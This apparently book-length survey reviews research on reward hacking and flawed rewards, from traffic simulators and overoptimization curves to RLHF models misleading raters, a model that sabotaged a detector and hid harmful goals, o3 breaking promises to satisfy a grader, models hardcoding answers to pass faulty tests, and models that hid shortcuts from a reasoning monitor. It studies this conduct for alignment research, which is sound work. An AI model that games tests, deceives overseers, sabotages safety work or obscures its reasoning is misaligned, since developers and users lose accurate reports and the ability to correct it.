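The clearest case is the proxy that rewards average speed. Suppose nine cars are driving along a highway and a tenth, which the policy controls, is waiting to join. If it merges, the others have to brake, and all ten travel at 25 metres per second. If it never merges, the other nine travel at 30, and the average over all ten is 27. The proxy reward is therefore higher when the tenth car stays on the ramp, even though its passengers never reach their destination. These speeds are invented, but Pan and colleagues observed this behaviour. Small networks merged, but networks above a certain size stopped their cars on the ramp, a failure that extrapolating from the smaller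 networks would not have predicted.

The table also fits the earlier example of the student's sleep, in which halving a weight did little harm but leaving sleep out was ruinous. Four of the proxies gave some component the wrong weight, and only one of these lowered the true reward. The other five measured the wrong thing, or measured the right thing in only one place, and four of these lowered the true reward, though nine cases are too few to establish a rule.

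Most of the flawed proxies would have passed a simple check for correlation with the true reward. Pan and colleagues measured this correlation over 30 runs of a policy and found hacking even where it was clearly positive. They also tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing each policy's actions with those of a trusted policy. Random guessing would rank a bad policy as more suspicious than a good one half the time, and each of their detectors did so less than 60% of the time on at least one task.

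Two of the five failures are open to dispute, though the traffic failures are much harder to defend. In the insulin task, the larger networks reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar more than the smaller ones did. They count as failures because the chosen true reward was cost, and the extra insulin, at 32 cents a unit, cost more than it saved in emergency visits at $1,350 each. Many patients would prefer the larger networks. In the epidemic task, the larger network imposed restrictions earlier and kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low, but scored worse on political cost.

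### The over-optimization curve

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied learned proxies instead of the hand-written ones used in the simulators. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion weights in place of human raters. This "gold" model compared 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained much smaller proxy reward models on its choices, optimized a language model against a proxy, and scored the resulting answers with the gold model.

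They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers to a question and the proxy picks the best. They measured how far each method had moved from the starting model by d, the square root of the KL divergence. The gold score R, set to zero for the starting model, followed a different curve for each method:

best-of-n: R = d × (α − β × d)

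reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × ln d)

The gain coefficient α determines how quickly the true score rises at first, and the penalty coefficient β determines how soon it starts to fall. For best-of-n with α = 1 and β = 0.1, the true score peaks at a distance of 5, where it is 5 × (1 − 0.5) = 2.5, and returns to zero at a distance of 10. The table adds a reinforcement learning curve with α = 1 and β = 0.4. All the coefficients are invented.

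| Distance d | True score, best-of-n | True score, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 1.88 | 1.58 |
| 5 | 2.50 | 1.78 |
| 7.5 | 1.88 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.79 |
| 15 | −7.50 | −1.25 |

The proxy score rises with every row of the table. At a distance of 10, a developer using best-of-n who watched only the proxy would report their best results so far, even though the system would be no better than the one they started with.

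The round numbers are too favorable to best-of-n, since a distance of 5 would take about 200 billion answers per question. The largest real experiment used 60,000 answers, a distance of about 3.2, and the measured curves turned down sooner than the invented one. That experiment also tested the formula. Gao and colleagues had chosen it after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and the formula correctly predicted the results for larger numbers.

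If the reward models' errors had been independent and normally distributed, as in the earlier example, the true score would have kept rising. The downturn therefore shows that the errors were of a worse kind. Gao and colleagues mainly blame extremal Goodhart, because optimization moved the answers away from those the proxy was trained on.

Improving the proxy, with either a larger reward model or more comparisons, raised the true score, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons a reward model did little better than chance. Policy size mattered less than the traffic results might suggest. A policy with 6 billion weights reached its peak true score at almost the same distance as one with 1.2 billion, and the gap between its proxy and true scores was about the same. This is evidence against a simple rule that bigger models exploit a flawed reward more, though it comes from only two sizes.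 It doesn't contradict the traffic results, where a larger network learned a trick that smaller ones had missed.

Later work has used the same design with different models. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses a gold model with 70 billion weights and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. It proposes a new formula, based on the square root of a logarithm, which fits well across proxy sizes, levels of noise in the preferences, and methods of optimization. The exact equations from 2022 are therefore best treated as good descriptions of one set of experiments. Some imperfect proxies also produce no hump. Wahi's example is a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. It gives every answer the wrong score but ranks them all correctly, so selecting for it does no harm.

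*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) tests a newer kind of grader, language models that judge writing. Some reasoned before giving a verdict and others answered at once. The reasoning graders were better at judging a fixed set of answers, but policies trained with the quick graders as rewards usually performed better. Partly trained graders sometimes made better rewards than fully trained ones. Making the grader larger helped, even when it was already larger than the policy. The results cover one kind of task and particular training methods, so they don't show that reasoning is bad for graders in general. They do bear on Matthew Barnett's suggestion that developers could use a language model's judgement as a value function, because in these experiments a grader's accuracy on ordinary examples did not predict how well it worked as a reward.

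### Stopping early and starting again

Given these curves, an obvious precaution is to stop training before the true score falls. Gao and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty had much the same effect. The penalty limited how far the policy moved, and at any given distance it raised the proxy score but did not measurably improve the true score. They caution that this finding may be sensitive to the training settings.

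Stopping too early is usually a less serious mistake than stopping too late. The reinforcement learning curve in the table peaks at a distance of about 4.5. A developer who stops at 2 still gets about 80% of the possible gain, while one who continues to 12 loses nearly all of it. But the developer can't find the peak from the proxy alone and needs some other measure of quality.

Developers can also collect fresh judgements during training and fit a new reward model to them. Gao and colleagues calculated what this might achieve over k equal rounds:

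extra true score = β × d × ln k

With β = 0.4, a distance of 5 and four rounds, the gain is an extra 2.8, which would more than double the 1.78 in the table. They derived this gain from simplifying assumptions and did not test it. It also depends on fresh judgements being accurate, which a gold model's judgements are by definition.

### When the raters are people

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used human raters and two tasks with answer keys. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Raters had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, a model wrote a program, and experienced student programmers had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. The researchers paid raters more for correct judgements and did not tell them whether an output came from the model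 before or after RLHF.

They ran the reading task with two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and one on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For programming, they rewarded code that passed each problem's two simplest tests, because a pilot study found that people mostly check programs with a few easy tests. This crude rule agreed with human verdicts almost as well as the raters agreed with one another.

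| Task and reward | Wrong outputs that raters approved, before and after RLHF | All verdicts that were mistaken, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, specialised reward model | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Overall approval rose by between 6 and 14 percentage points, while the models' accuracy hardly changed. The figures for wrong outputs cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so a change in the mix of questions cannot explain them. Laziness cannot explain them either, since the programmers spent slightly longer on the post-RLHF outputs and wrote slightly more tests.

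Wen and colleagues also trained models with rewards based on true correctness. Those models became more accurate, and their mistakes misled people far less often. The problem therefore came from the rewards rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

The models had learned to make their mistakes harder to spot. Before RLHF, a model might start by arguing for one answer and end up arguing for the other. After RLHF, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. Its programs also became harder to read, so raters had to rely on their own tests, and wrong programs often passed all of those. One such program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, while the pre-RLHF model's attempt passed 58.3% of the full set. Nobody had trained the models to mislead, and these results could have occurred without any model intending to.

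This is a small version of the problem in Yudkowsky's item 20, that raters make systematic errors, but the raters here were hurried. The answer key for the reading task came from people working without a time limit, so people could find the right answers when they had time. Much of the feedback companies collect is hurried too. The models were small by today's standards, with about 7 billion weights each.

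*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a related result on misleading language. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses got the top satisfaction rating. When tested as a shopping assistant, the model also made more unverified claims and used more empty rhetoric, weasel words and paltering (misleading people with true statements).

### Training against many proxies at once

Early stopping still relies on a single proxy. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) instead train against a set of possible rewards. They start with a reference policy that behaves acceptably, and assume that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of r in the situations this policy encounters. Many rewards have that correlation with the proxy. At each step, the algorithm finds the one on which the current policy would do worst, and trains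 the policy to do better on it.

The method builds on work by Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan, who penalized a policy for straying from the reference policy's usual situations. Liu and colleagues worked out the worst case exactly:

worst-case gain = r × G − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − G²)

G is the new policy's proxy gain over the reference policy, in standard deviations. χ² measures how differently the two policies distribute their time among situations and actions, and gets very large if the new policy favours situations or actions that were rare under the reference policy.

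Suppose r is 0.6, so √(1 − r²) is 0.8. A cautious policy with a proxy gain of 1 and a χ² of 1.25 has a worst-case gain of 0.6 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2. A bolder policy with a proxy gain of 2 and a χ² of 8 has a worst-case gain of 1.2 − 0.8 × 2 = −0.4. Ordinary training would select the bolder policy for its higher proxy gain, while robust training would select the cautious one.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on five tasks, including a small RLHF task and traffic, epidemic and insulin simulations from the 2022 study. Its policies outperformed those of Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan's method in the worst case and remained competitive on the true reward. The worst-case result is less surprising because the method trains directly for the worst case.

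One larger difficulty is that a developer does not know r and has no principled way to choose it. The researchers tried several values for each task and settled on values ranging from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin. Another larger difficulty is that the guarantee covers only situations that the reference policy visits. When a policy went outside them, the researchers left that run out of the worst-case scores and separately reported how often this happened. But unfamiliar situations are where a capable system would probably find new ways to exploit a reward.

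Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, gives less weight to rewards that look unreliable, as judged by disagreement among several learned estimates of an action's value and disagreement among raters. The method cut hacking incidents by up to 93.6% in small grid worlds and simulated robot-control tasks, with three artificial annotators as the raters. It assumes that rewards are most wrong where people or models disagree. Wen and colleagues' experiment gives some reason to doubt this, because RLHF raised the error rates of between 71% and 90% of the raters, depending on the reward. If most raters make the same mistake, they agree, and the discount never applies.

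### The coin at the end of the level

All these remedies address incorrect rewards, but in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on correct ones. One agent played CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. The agent received 10 points for reaching the coin and no points for anything else. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

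The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The training reward was not the problem, because it gives nothing for running past the coin. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. It had apparently learned to go right rather than to reach the wall or the coin.

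A success rate alone would hide this. In a rerun, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, but the researchers estimated that an agent that couldn't see coins would run into 55.50% of them on its way. The remaining 3.63 points may only reflect better survival.

The network also had a critic, which predicts how much reward is still to come. Its predictions were highest just before the end wall, whether or not a coin was in view. A single training run with a correct reward therefore produced two different errors, since the critic associated the wall with reward but the policy ran past it.

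In another test, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. The training reward doesn't determine whether that was a mistake, because colour and shape had always gone together in training. In Yudkowsky's tank story, the weather and the presence of tanks had gone together in the same way.

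The experiment supports the narrow claim in Yudkowsky's item 16, that training on an exact and simple score need not produce a system that pursues it. It also shows that the error is sometimes easy to correct, since placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeats the original result and reports that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. In a maze, however, the agent kept heading for the corner where the cheese was usually placed until the cheese's position varied quite widely in training. In each case the researchers knew which correlation to remove because they had created it.

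### Simulated agents and frontier models

The coin agent and the networks in the traffic simulator began training with no knowledge of the world, and one trusted traffic policy had a hidden layer of only four units. A language model knows what coins, graders and reward hacking are before reinforcement learning starts. This knowledge may help it learn the intended goal, or find flaws in a reward that a simulated driver would find only by accident. The CoinRun results don't show which effect is stronger, and nobody can estimate from the agent's failure rate how often a frontier model will learn the wrong goal.

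Simulated raters have a different weakness. Gao and colleagues treated the gold model's scores as correct by definition, so a policy could exploit the proxy but could not deceive the rater. The gold and proxy models also shared an architecture. A small reward model may learn to match a larger one of the same kind more easily than it can learn to match people's judgments. If so, the experiment understates how soon real RLHF goes wrong.

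The developers of a frontier model also have no reward function that measures the true objective, so they can see the proxy score rise but cannot compare it with the true score. The closest substitute is a check that training never uses, such as a new set of tests or a slow review by experts, but that check is itself a proxy.

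## Experiments on what language models learn from flawed rewards

The CoinRun agent could learn to run right but not to be dishonest, because it had no concept of honesty. A language model is trained on text about honesty, cheating, graders and rogue machines before reinforcement learning begins. If a reward favours special-casing the tests, the model might learn only that trick, or something much broader. Several groups have now trained language models on tasks with known flaws and looked for changes in behaviour that the reward never scored.

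### From hacked tests to sabotage

The best-known of these experiments comes from Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright et al., 2025). The researchers told a pretrained model about some ways to cheat, either by training it on invented documents that described them or by putting hints in the prompt. One cheat was to end the program before any test could run, with a signal that normally means success. They then used reinforcement learning to train the model on real coding tasks from Anthropic's production training, choosing tasks on which the cheats worked.

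The model learned to cheat, as expected. At about the same point in training, it also began to misbehave in tests unrelated to passing coding tasks. When the researchers asked about its goals, half of its responses contained private reasoning about harmful aims and how to hide them. In one, it reasoned that its real goal was to hack into Anthropic's servers, then told the user that it wanted to be helpful. The researchers also asked it to work on the code for their own study by helping to build a detector for reward hacking. It tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time, and its detectors were on average 65% as effective as they should have been.

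This is an example of emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour produces many other kinds. Researchers had already seen it in models trained to write insecure code, which went on to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice, according to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). MacDiarmid and colleagues think the cause is that models learn from human writing during pretraining to associate cheating with other misconduct, so training that strengthens one may strengthen the other.

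The experiment combines two failures that are easier to study separately. The reward function was at fault for the first, because it gave a high score to programs that skipped the tests. But training on this flawed reward also led the model to sabotage a detector and lie about its goals, which the reward function never gave credit for.

MacDiarmid and colleagues made the effect more likely by telling the model about the hacks and selecting tasks that allowed them. Still, Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced it with a different model, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They took 103 coding problems, made the test cases wrong so that an honest solution would fail, and described two hacks in the prompt. In most runs the model learned to cheat, and its misalignment scores rose as it did so. The scores did not rise in runs where it never learned to cheat.

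The scores combined ten measures, eight of which came from conversations in which another AI probed the model for bad behaviour. The other two tested whether the model would blackmail someone to stop a new monitoring system, and whether it would frame a human colleague for breaking financial rules so that its own trading programme would expand.

Other experiments have produced open models that cheat habitually but show inconsistent signs of wider misconduct, or almost none. Those experiments used different models, tasks and ways of introducing the hacks, and nobody has established which differences matter. A developer who finds that a model has learned to cheat therefore has reason to look for worse behaviour, but can't assume it is there.

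### Why chat training fixed only part of the problem

Anthropic's researchers then gave the misaligned model ordinary safety training, using RLHF on prompts that resembled chatbot conversations. The misbehaviour disappeared on tests that also resembled conversations, but Dubiński and colleagues report that up to 70% of it remained on agentic tests, in which the model used tools and carried out a task. A developer who ran only the conversational tests would have concluded that the training had fixed the problem.

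The reward in the safety training may have been perfectly accurate for the conversations it covered, but a model can earn a high reward by behaving well in conversations without changing how it behaves elsewhere. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that more varied safety training worked better, which fits this explanation.

Dubiński and colleagues built small examples that make the gap easier to see. In one, they trained GPT-4o on recipes. Of these, 20% were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless and contained no fish. The trained model gave no misaligned answers to a standard set of questions. But 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, and 4.3% were misaligned when a user asked for a quick way to make money in the maritime industry. The model had learned to be harmful in settings connected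 with the sea, even when the question wasn't about recipes.

In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. The model's answers looked almost entirely safe until the researchers asked it to format its answers like code. The rate of misaligned answers then rose about tenfold, though only to 0.41%. The conversation training had therefore removed most of the problem, even for code-formatted answers, which it did not cover. The remaining misalignment would matter mainly in a model that answers millions of requests, or in one whose rare failures could be very harmful.

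Both experiments used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples, rather than reinforcement learning. They show that this kind of hidden misbehaviour is possible, but not how common it is in commercial models.

### Giving the model permission to cheat

One remedy in Anthropic's study, called inoculation prompting, was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable. Developers add an instruction like this to the training prompt and leave it out when they test or release the model. Jose and Stastny, for example, told their model that its only goal was to pass the tests and that reward hacking counted as aligned behaviour in this case.

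With inoculation, the model in Anthropic's experiment still hacked its training tasks, but its wider misalignment fell by 75% to 90%. In Jose and Stastny's version, inoculated models that had learned to cheat scored about the same as models that had never learned to. However, they note that another replication found no measurable benefit.

It is odd that permission changes what the model learns, because in the sorting example special-casing the tests gets a credit of +0.75 whether or not the prompt allows it, and the training algorithm makes the same kind of adjustment to the weights. But the same flawed reward can teach quite different things, depending on how the model interprets its own behaviour. Training without permission strengthens whatever leads the model to cheat against its developers' wishes, while training with permission strengthens whatever leads it to follow a slightly strange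 instruction, which human writing does not associate with sabotage.

This weakens a simple version of the argument that flawed rewards lead to disaster, since developers can sometimes limit the damage without finding the flaw. It also supports Yudkowsky's item 16, because the score did not determine what the model learned. Rogero adds that nobody understands very well why inoculation works, and that MacDiarmid and colleagues recommend it as one of several layers of defence. Anthropic has nevertheless begun using it to train Claude.

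Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculation can also hide a problem instead of removing it. They trained GPT-4.1 on a dataset containing 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. Without inoculation, the model said it was Hitler 31% of the time when asked its name in the format used for those examples. They then repeated the training with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. In most runs, the resulting model almost never claimed to be Hitler without the instruction but did so nearly every time with it.

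In some runs, other instructions had a similar effect, including one to be funny when role-playing and even one never to adopt unexpected characters. The model seems to have responded to the subject and wording of the instruction more than to its meaning. Even if developers stopped using the original instruction after training, they could hardly avoid everything that resembles it.

This is probably less of a problem in Anthropic's training, partly because in reinforcement learning the model learns from its own attempts, whereas most of these experiments had it imitate text from elsewhere. Dubiński and colleagues tested this difference by training GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction to answer wrongly. When it was later asked other questions with the same instruction, it gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time if it had been trained on another model's wrong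 answers, and 11.6% if it had been trained on its own.

Anthropic's model also reasoned in writing before it acted. When DeepSeek-V3.1 learned from wrong answers with written reasoning, the equivalent rate was 3.1%, compared with 18.4% without reasoning in an earlier version of the experiment. The reasoning usually included an explanation that the user wanted a wrong answer, so it may have worked as a longer and more specific form of permission. Neither feature removed the effect completely, and nobody has yet tested for it thoroughly under full reinforcement learning.

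### Beliefs that do not survive training

An instruction works only for training that the developer controls. Jose and Stastny tested whether they could inoculate a model in advance by changing its beliefs about reward hacking. They generated about 56,000 synthetic documents, totaling around 200 million tokens, that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix weaknesses. One was a magazine-style article about how AI safety researchers came to welcome reward hacking. They trained Llama on these documents mixed with ordinary text, and then on the hackable coding tasks.

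The documents appeared to work. Before reinforcement learning, the model spoke favourably of reward hacking, defended its view in debates, and approved of examples of its own cheating. But after it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. The four runs with documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, and the five without scored between 0.25 and 0.36. If the documents made no difference, the chance that these four runs would have the four highest scores is 1 in 126:

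number of ways to choose 4 runs from 9 = (9 × 8 × 7 × 6) / (4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 126

Part of the gap existed before any reinforcement learning, because the documents alone made the model more willing to blackmail someone to stop the monitoring system. Leaving out the blackmail test did not change the overall result.

A second set of documents had the intended effect. These described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences, a link the model did not already make. After learning to cheat, the model gave noticeably more consequentialist answers to ethical questions. Jose and Stastny suggest that documents can create a new association more easily than override an old one, and that their first set may even have strengthened the link between hacking and misconduct. This is only a plausible guess, because they tested one model with a fairly small amount of training.

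The firmer practical lesson is that developers cannot rely on a model's statements about reward hacking to predict what a flawed reward will teach it. The model's answers were what the researchers wanted to hear but gave the wrong impression of how later training would change it. This result does not directly affect Matthew Barnett's proposal to use a model's stated judgements as a value function, since those judgements may be sensible.

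### Opposite beliefs about the grader

Reward-seeking is hard to detect in a model because it can produce the same behavior as other motives, just as an accountant who cares about audits may keep the same books as one who cares about accuracy. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to test for it. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, did the work with OpenAI.

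They change what a model believes about the grader and see whether its behaviour changes too. A simple case uses a choice of style in Python code. A programmer can build a list with a loop or with a more compact expression called a comprehension, and either is fine. The researchers make two copies of the same model. They train one on synthetic documents in which the grader rewards comprehensions and users prefer loops. They train the other on documents in which the preferences are the other way round. Each copy sees about 20 million tokens of memos, articles and manuals, divided equally between the two preferences. Both copies then do the same coding tasks, with no mention of either preference, and the researchers calculate:

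gap = share of comprehensions when the grader wants them − share when users want them

Suppose the first copy uses comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%. The gap is +50 points, so the model leans towards the grader. The gap would be negative for a model that follows users and near zero for one that ignores both.

The documents have to give the grader and the users opposite preferences because a model may otherwise infer that everyone agrees. In an early trial, the researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership. After it learned from documents that European law favoured comprehensions, it inferred that the leadership must support the law and began to use comprehensions. Similarly, a model with the goal of pleasing users could follow the grader's preference because it treated that preference as evidence of what users prefer.

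The researchers also avoided stating the preferences in the prompt, because a capable model might recognise such a prompt as a test and choose the answer that would make it look good. The documents described only what people and graders preferred, not how AIs behaved, so they gave the model no behaviour to imitate.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right target for all three. On three other sets of tasks, it failed for the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers blame weak training rather than the method, and they may be right, since the original model already favoured the grader.

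### A promise to a supervisor

Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved stages, of OpenAI's o3 during reinforcement learning meant to improve its abilities. On average across 14 coding evaluations, the model became more likely to side with the grader as training went on. Its choices between users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law changed much less, so it had not simply become more responsive to authority generally.

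Coding style is harmless, so they repeated the experiment with honesty. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI's leadership insisted on honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The test required the model to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, but it could complete the coding task only by using the tool. The table gives the share of attempts in which the model broke its promise:

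| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late checkpoint | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The change of belief roughly doubled the early checkpoint's odds of breaking the promise and multiplied the late checkpoint's odds by nearly 70. A second test, in which the model could complete its task by falsifying figures in a report, showed a similar pattern.

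The late checkpoint's rate was already close to 87% before it saw any documents, so that figure does not mean that the documents corrupted an honest model. The model's honesty depended heavily on what it thought the grader rewarded. When it believed the grader rewarded honesty, it kept its promise 91% of the time, even though its developers supposedly wanted the task finished.

The researchers also tested models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tests. On the choice between comprehensions and loops, the average gap in favour of the grader was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version trained to cheat. Because the documents never mentioned the cheats this version had learned, the increase suggests a broader habit of following the grader. The effect was much weaker in Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, where the gap rose from 2 points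 to 15.

None of the o3 checkpoints had received safety training, and OpenAI did not release them in this form. The results show what reinforcement learning for ability can do by itself, but they don't measure how often the released o3 would break a promise. Safety training might remove the tendency. It might also teach a reward-seeking model that graders reward honesty, and the model would then behave well wherever it expected to be graded. Højmark and colleagues expect this to become a problem but did not test it.

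The increase also comes from only one training run of one model, on short tasks. Training on the documents may have changed the models in unintended ways. The researchers also had to adjust the method a good deal to make it work, so a small gap in a new model could mean either that the model does not seek reward or that the training on the documents did not work.

### Whether reward became the target

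These results challenge the claim that trained systems do not aim at reward, though they do not refute Turner's account of reward as something that strengthens habits. Højmark and colleagues cite Turner in agreeing that a model can earn high rewards without reasoning about reward, but o3 did sometimes reason about its grader. In one selected transcript, a user asked for an odd number, the model found a note indicating that the grader rewarded even ones, and it decided to give an even one. If such reasoning preceded successful attempts, Turner's account implies that reward would strengthen it. Turner may therefore be right about how reward works even if the reassuring implication, that models will not aim at reward, fails for models that already have a concept of graders.

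The experiment does not show whether o3 pursued the grader's approval for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking if its beliefs about the grader guide its behaviour, whether approval is an end or a means. Turner's prediction concerned systems that mainly seek reward for its own sake and try to influence the reward signal. The late checkpoint abandoned its task to satisfy the grader often enough to pass Turner's 70% threshold in this one test. But the documents had also made honesty more prominent, and the test did not measure whether the model would interfere with its reward.

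Yudkowsky's item 16 does not fit the results very neatly either. He expects training to produce a system with some goal other than its score, but a system that tracks its grader is at least close to pursuing its score. If such systems became common, the grader's accuracy would matter more, because the grader's mistakes would lead them to behave in ways that habit alone would not.

### One added instruction

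In a study from October 2026, a much simpler intervention stopped models from cheating altogether. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, gave seven models 20 small programming tasks, each with a written specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. In one task, the specification required a palindrome checker to ignore punctuation, but a test expected it to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". The models were told to follow the specification and not to change the tests, but also that the task would be accepted when all the tests passed.

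Two Claude models never cheated. The other five models, from OpenAI, Google and three Chinese developers, cheated in 88% of directly comparable attempts. When the researchers added an instruction that the specification took priority, no model cheated in any of 280 attempts, and in 279 the model left the faulty test failing and reported the conflict. The Claude models, which had not cheated before, made 80 of these attempts, so the drop from 88% to zero applies only to the other 200.

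One reading is that the models cheated because they were confused. The original instructions gave a goal and a rule without saying which took priority, and an employee given the same instructions might also wonder what to do. On this view, clearer instructions would stop the cheating.

The models' reasoning suggests that confusion is unlikely to explain all of the cheating. Ozer and Nti had two AI models judge 467 cases of it. One judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had also cheated in the experiment, so it was judging its own attempts as well as those of other models. In 97% of the cases, both judges agreed that the model had recognised the conflict. In 34%, the model described its own approach as a hack, as hardcoding or as cheating, and in 35% it considered whether anyone would notice. Only 30% of the final reports explained the conflict clearly. A model that was unsure which instruction mattered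 more could have chosen one and said so, as Kimi K3 usually did. Gemini 3.6 Flash never explained the conflict in 120 attempts.

The Claude models are further evidence that disposition matters. The same ambiguous instructions gave every model an opportunity to cheat, but the Claude models reported the conflict in 238 of 240 attempts. This difference between models matters because users will not foresee every conflict between a test and what they want.

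Besides settling the priority, the added instruction told the model not to change its code to fit the bad test and said that reporting the conflict was an acceptable outcome. A model that tries to obey the user would therefore stop cheating, but so would one that tries to satisfy a grader and now believes the grader will accept an honest failure. Højmark and colleagues found this kind of change when they convinced o3 that the grader rewarded honesty. To separate the two explanations, researchers could tell the model that the specification takes priority but that any failed test will lower its score.

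General appeals seem much less effective than a specific instruction. Rogero reports a test by the evaluation group METR in which a model hacked its task 80% of the time, and 70% of the time when asked not to reward hack. The tasks and models differ too much from Ozer and Nti's for a close comparison. Ozer and Nti's clarified condition was exploratory, added after their main experiment, and used tasks far simpler than most commercial programming. But it does show that these five models were able to behave honestly under pressure to pass the tests.

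### Penalising what a model writes down

Much of the evidence about motives in these experiments comes from models' written reasoning. Developers might want to penalise a model whenever that reasoning mentions a shortcut. Google accidentally did something similar in one training run, when its penalty for taking shortcuts covered the model's written reasoning. Google described the result in October 2026 in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*.

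Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them more than tripled, from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google cites the case to explain why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a passing program earns 1 point and any mention of a shortcut costs 1 point:

| Attempt | Points for passing | Penalty | Reward |
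|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the problem | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Takes a shortcut and mentions it | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Takes a shortcut without mentioning it | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The penalty lowers the score for cheating openly, but cheating without mentioning it still scores as well as honest work. Training can therefore produce silent cheating even if the model never plans to deceive anyone, because attempts that happen to leave out the incriminating words get more credit and become more common. The developers wanted fewer shortcuts, but the penalty partly measured how often the model admitted to them.

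Rogero describes earlier research with the same general result, in which models trained against a monitor of their reasoning learned to obscure that reasoning and kept hacking their rewards. Developers use written reasoning to find flaws in their rewards, so penalizing it can make a flawed reward look fixed.

### Good behaviour that carries over

If training a model on a narrow kind of cheating can lead to other misconduct, training it on a narrow kind of good behaviour might improve its behaviour more broadly. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tested this in *Teaching Claude Why*, using older Claude models that sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas.

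The most direct remedy, training the models on cases that resembled the test, improved their scores on that test but not their results in separate audits. Training them to advise people facing ethical dilemmas worked better. It reduced the models' own misbehaviour on the test to about zero, even though the advice concerned other people's conduct. Training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why) and on stories about AIs that behave well also helped.

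This is some of the best evidence that good behaviour can carry over to unfamiliar situations. It also suggests why training a model directly on cases like the test can disappoint. The model can improve on those cases by learning what to do in them, whereas giving advice about many different dilemmas requires it to work out what makes an action right. This difference may also help explain why permission to cheat works. In both cases, the reasons that accompany a behaviour during training seem to affect how far and in what form it spreads.

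The constitution documents succeeded where Jose and Stastny's documents about reward hacking failed, but the two cases differed. Jose and Stastny's documents tried to reverse a particular association, and the models then went through training that rewarded cheating. They accept that the much larger training behind a commercial model's constitution might be more effective. They also cite research at OpenAI by Tomek Korbak and colleagues, who found that the benefits of such documents often did not survive later training or appear in more realistic tests.

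Jack Lindsey gave a less encouraging assessment in December 2026, writing for Anthropic's interpretability team. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a general judgement, not a measured rate.

Yudkowsky's item 21 predicts that abilities will carry over further than alignment. Lindsey's judgement is consistent with that but does not establish it, since a proper test would compare how far each carries over as models become much more capable. Kutasov and colleagues' result shows that the outcome depends partly on the training method. For now, developers find out which methods have effects that carry over mainly by trying them and testing the model in situations unlike those in training.

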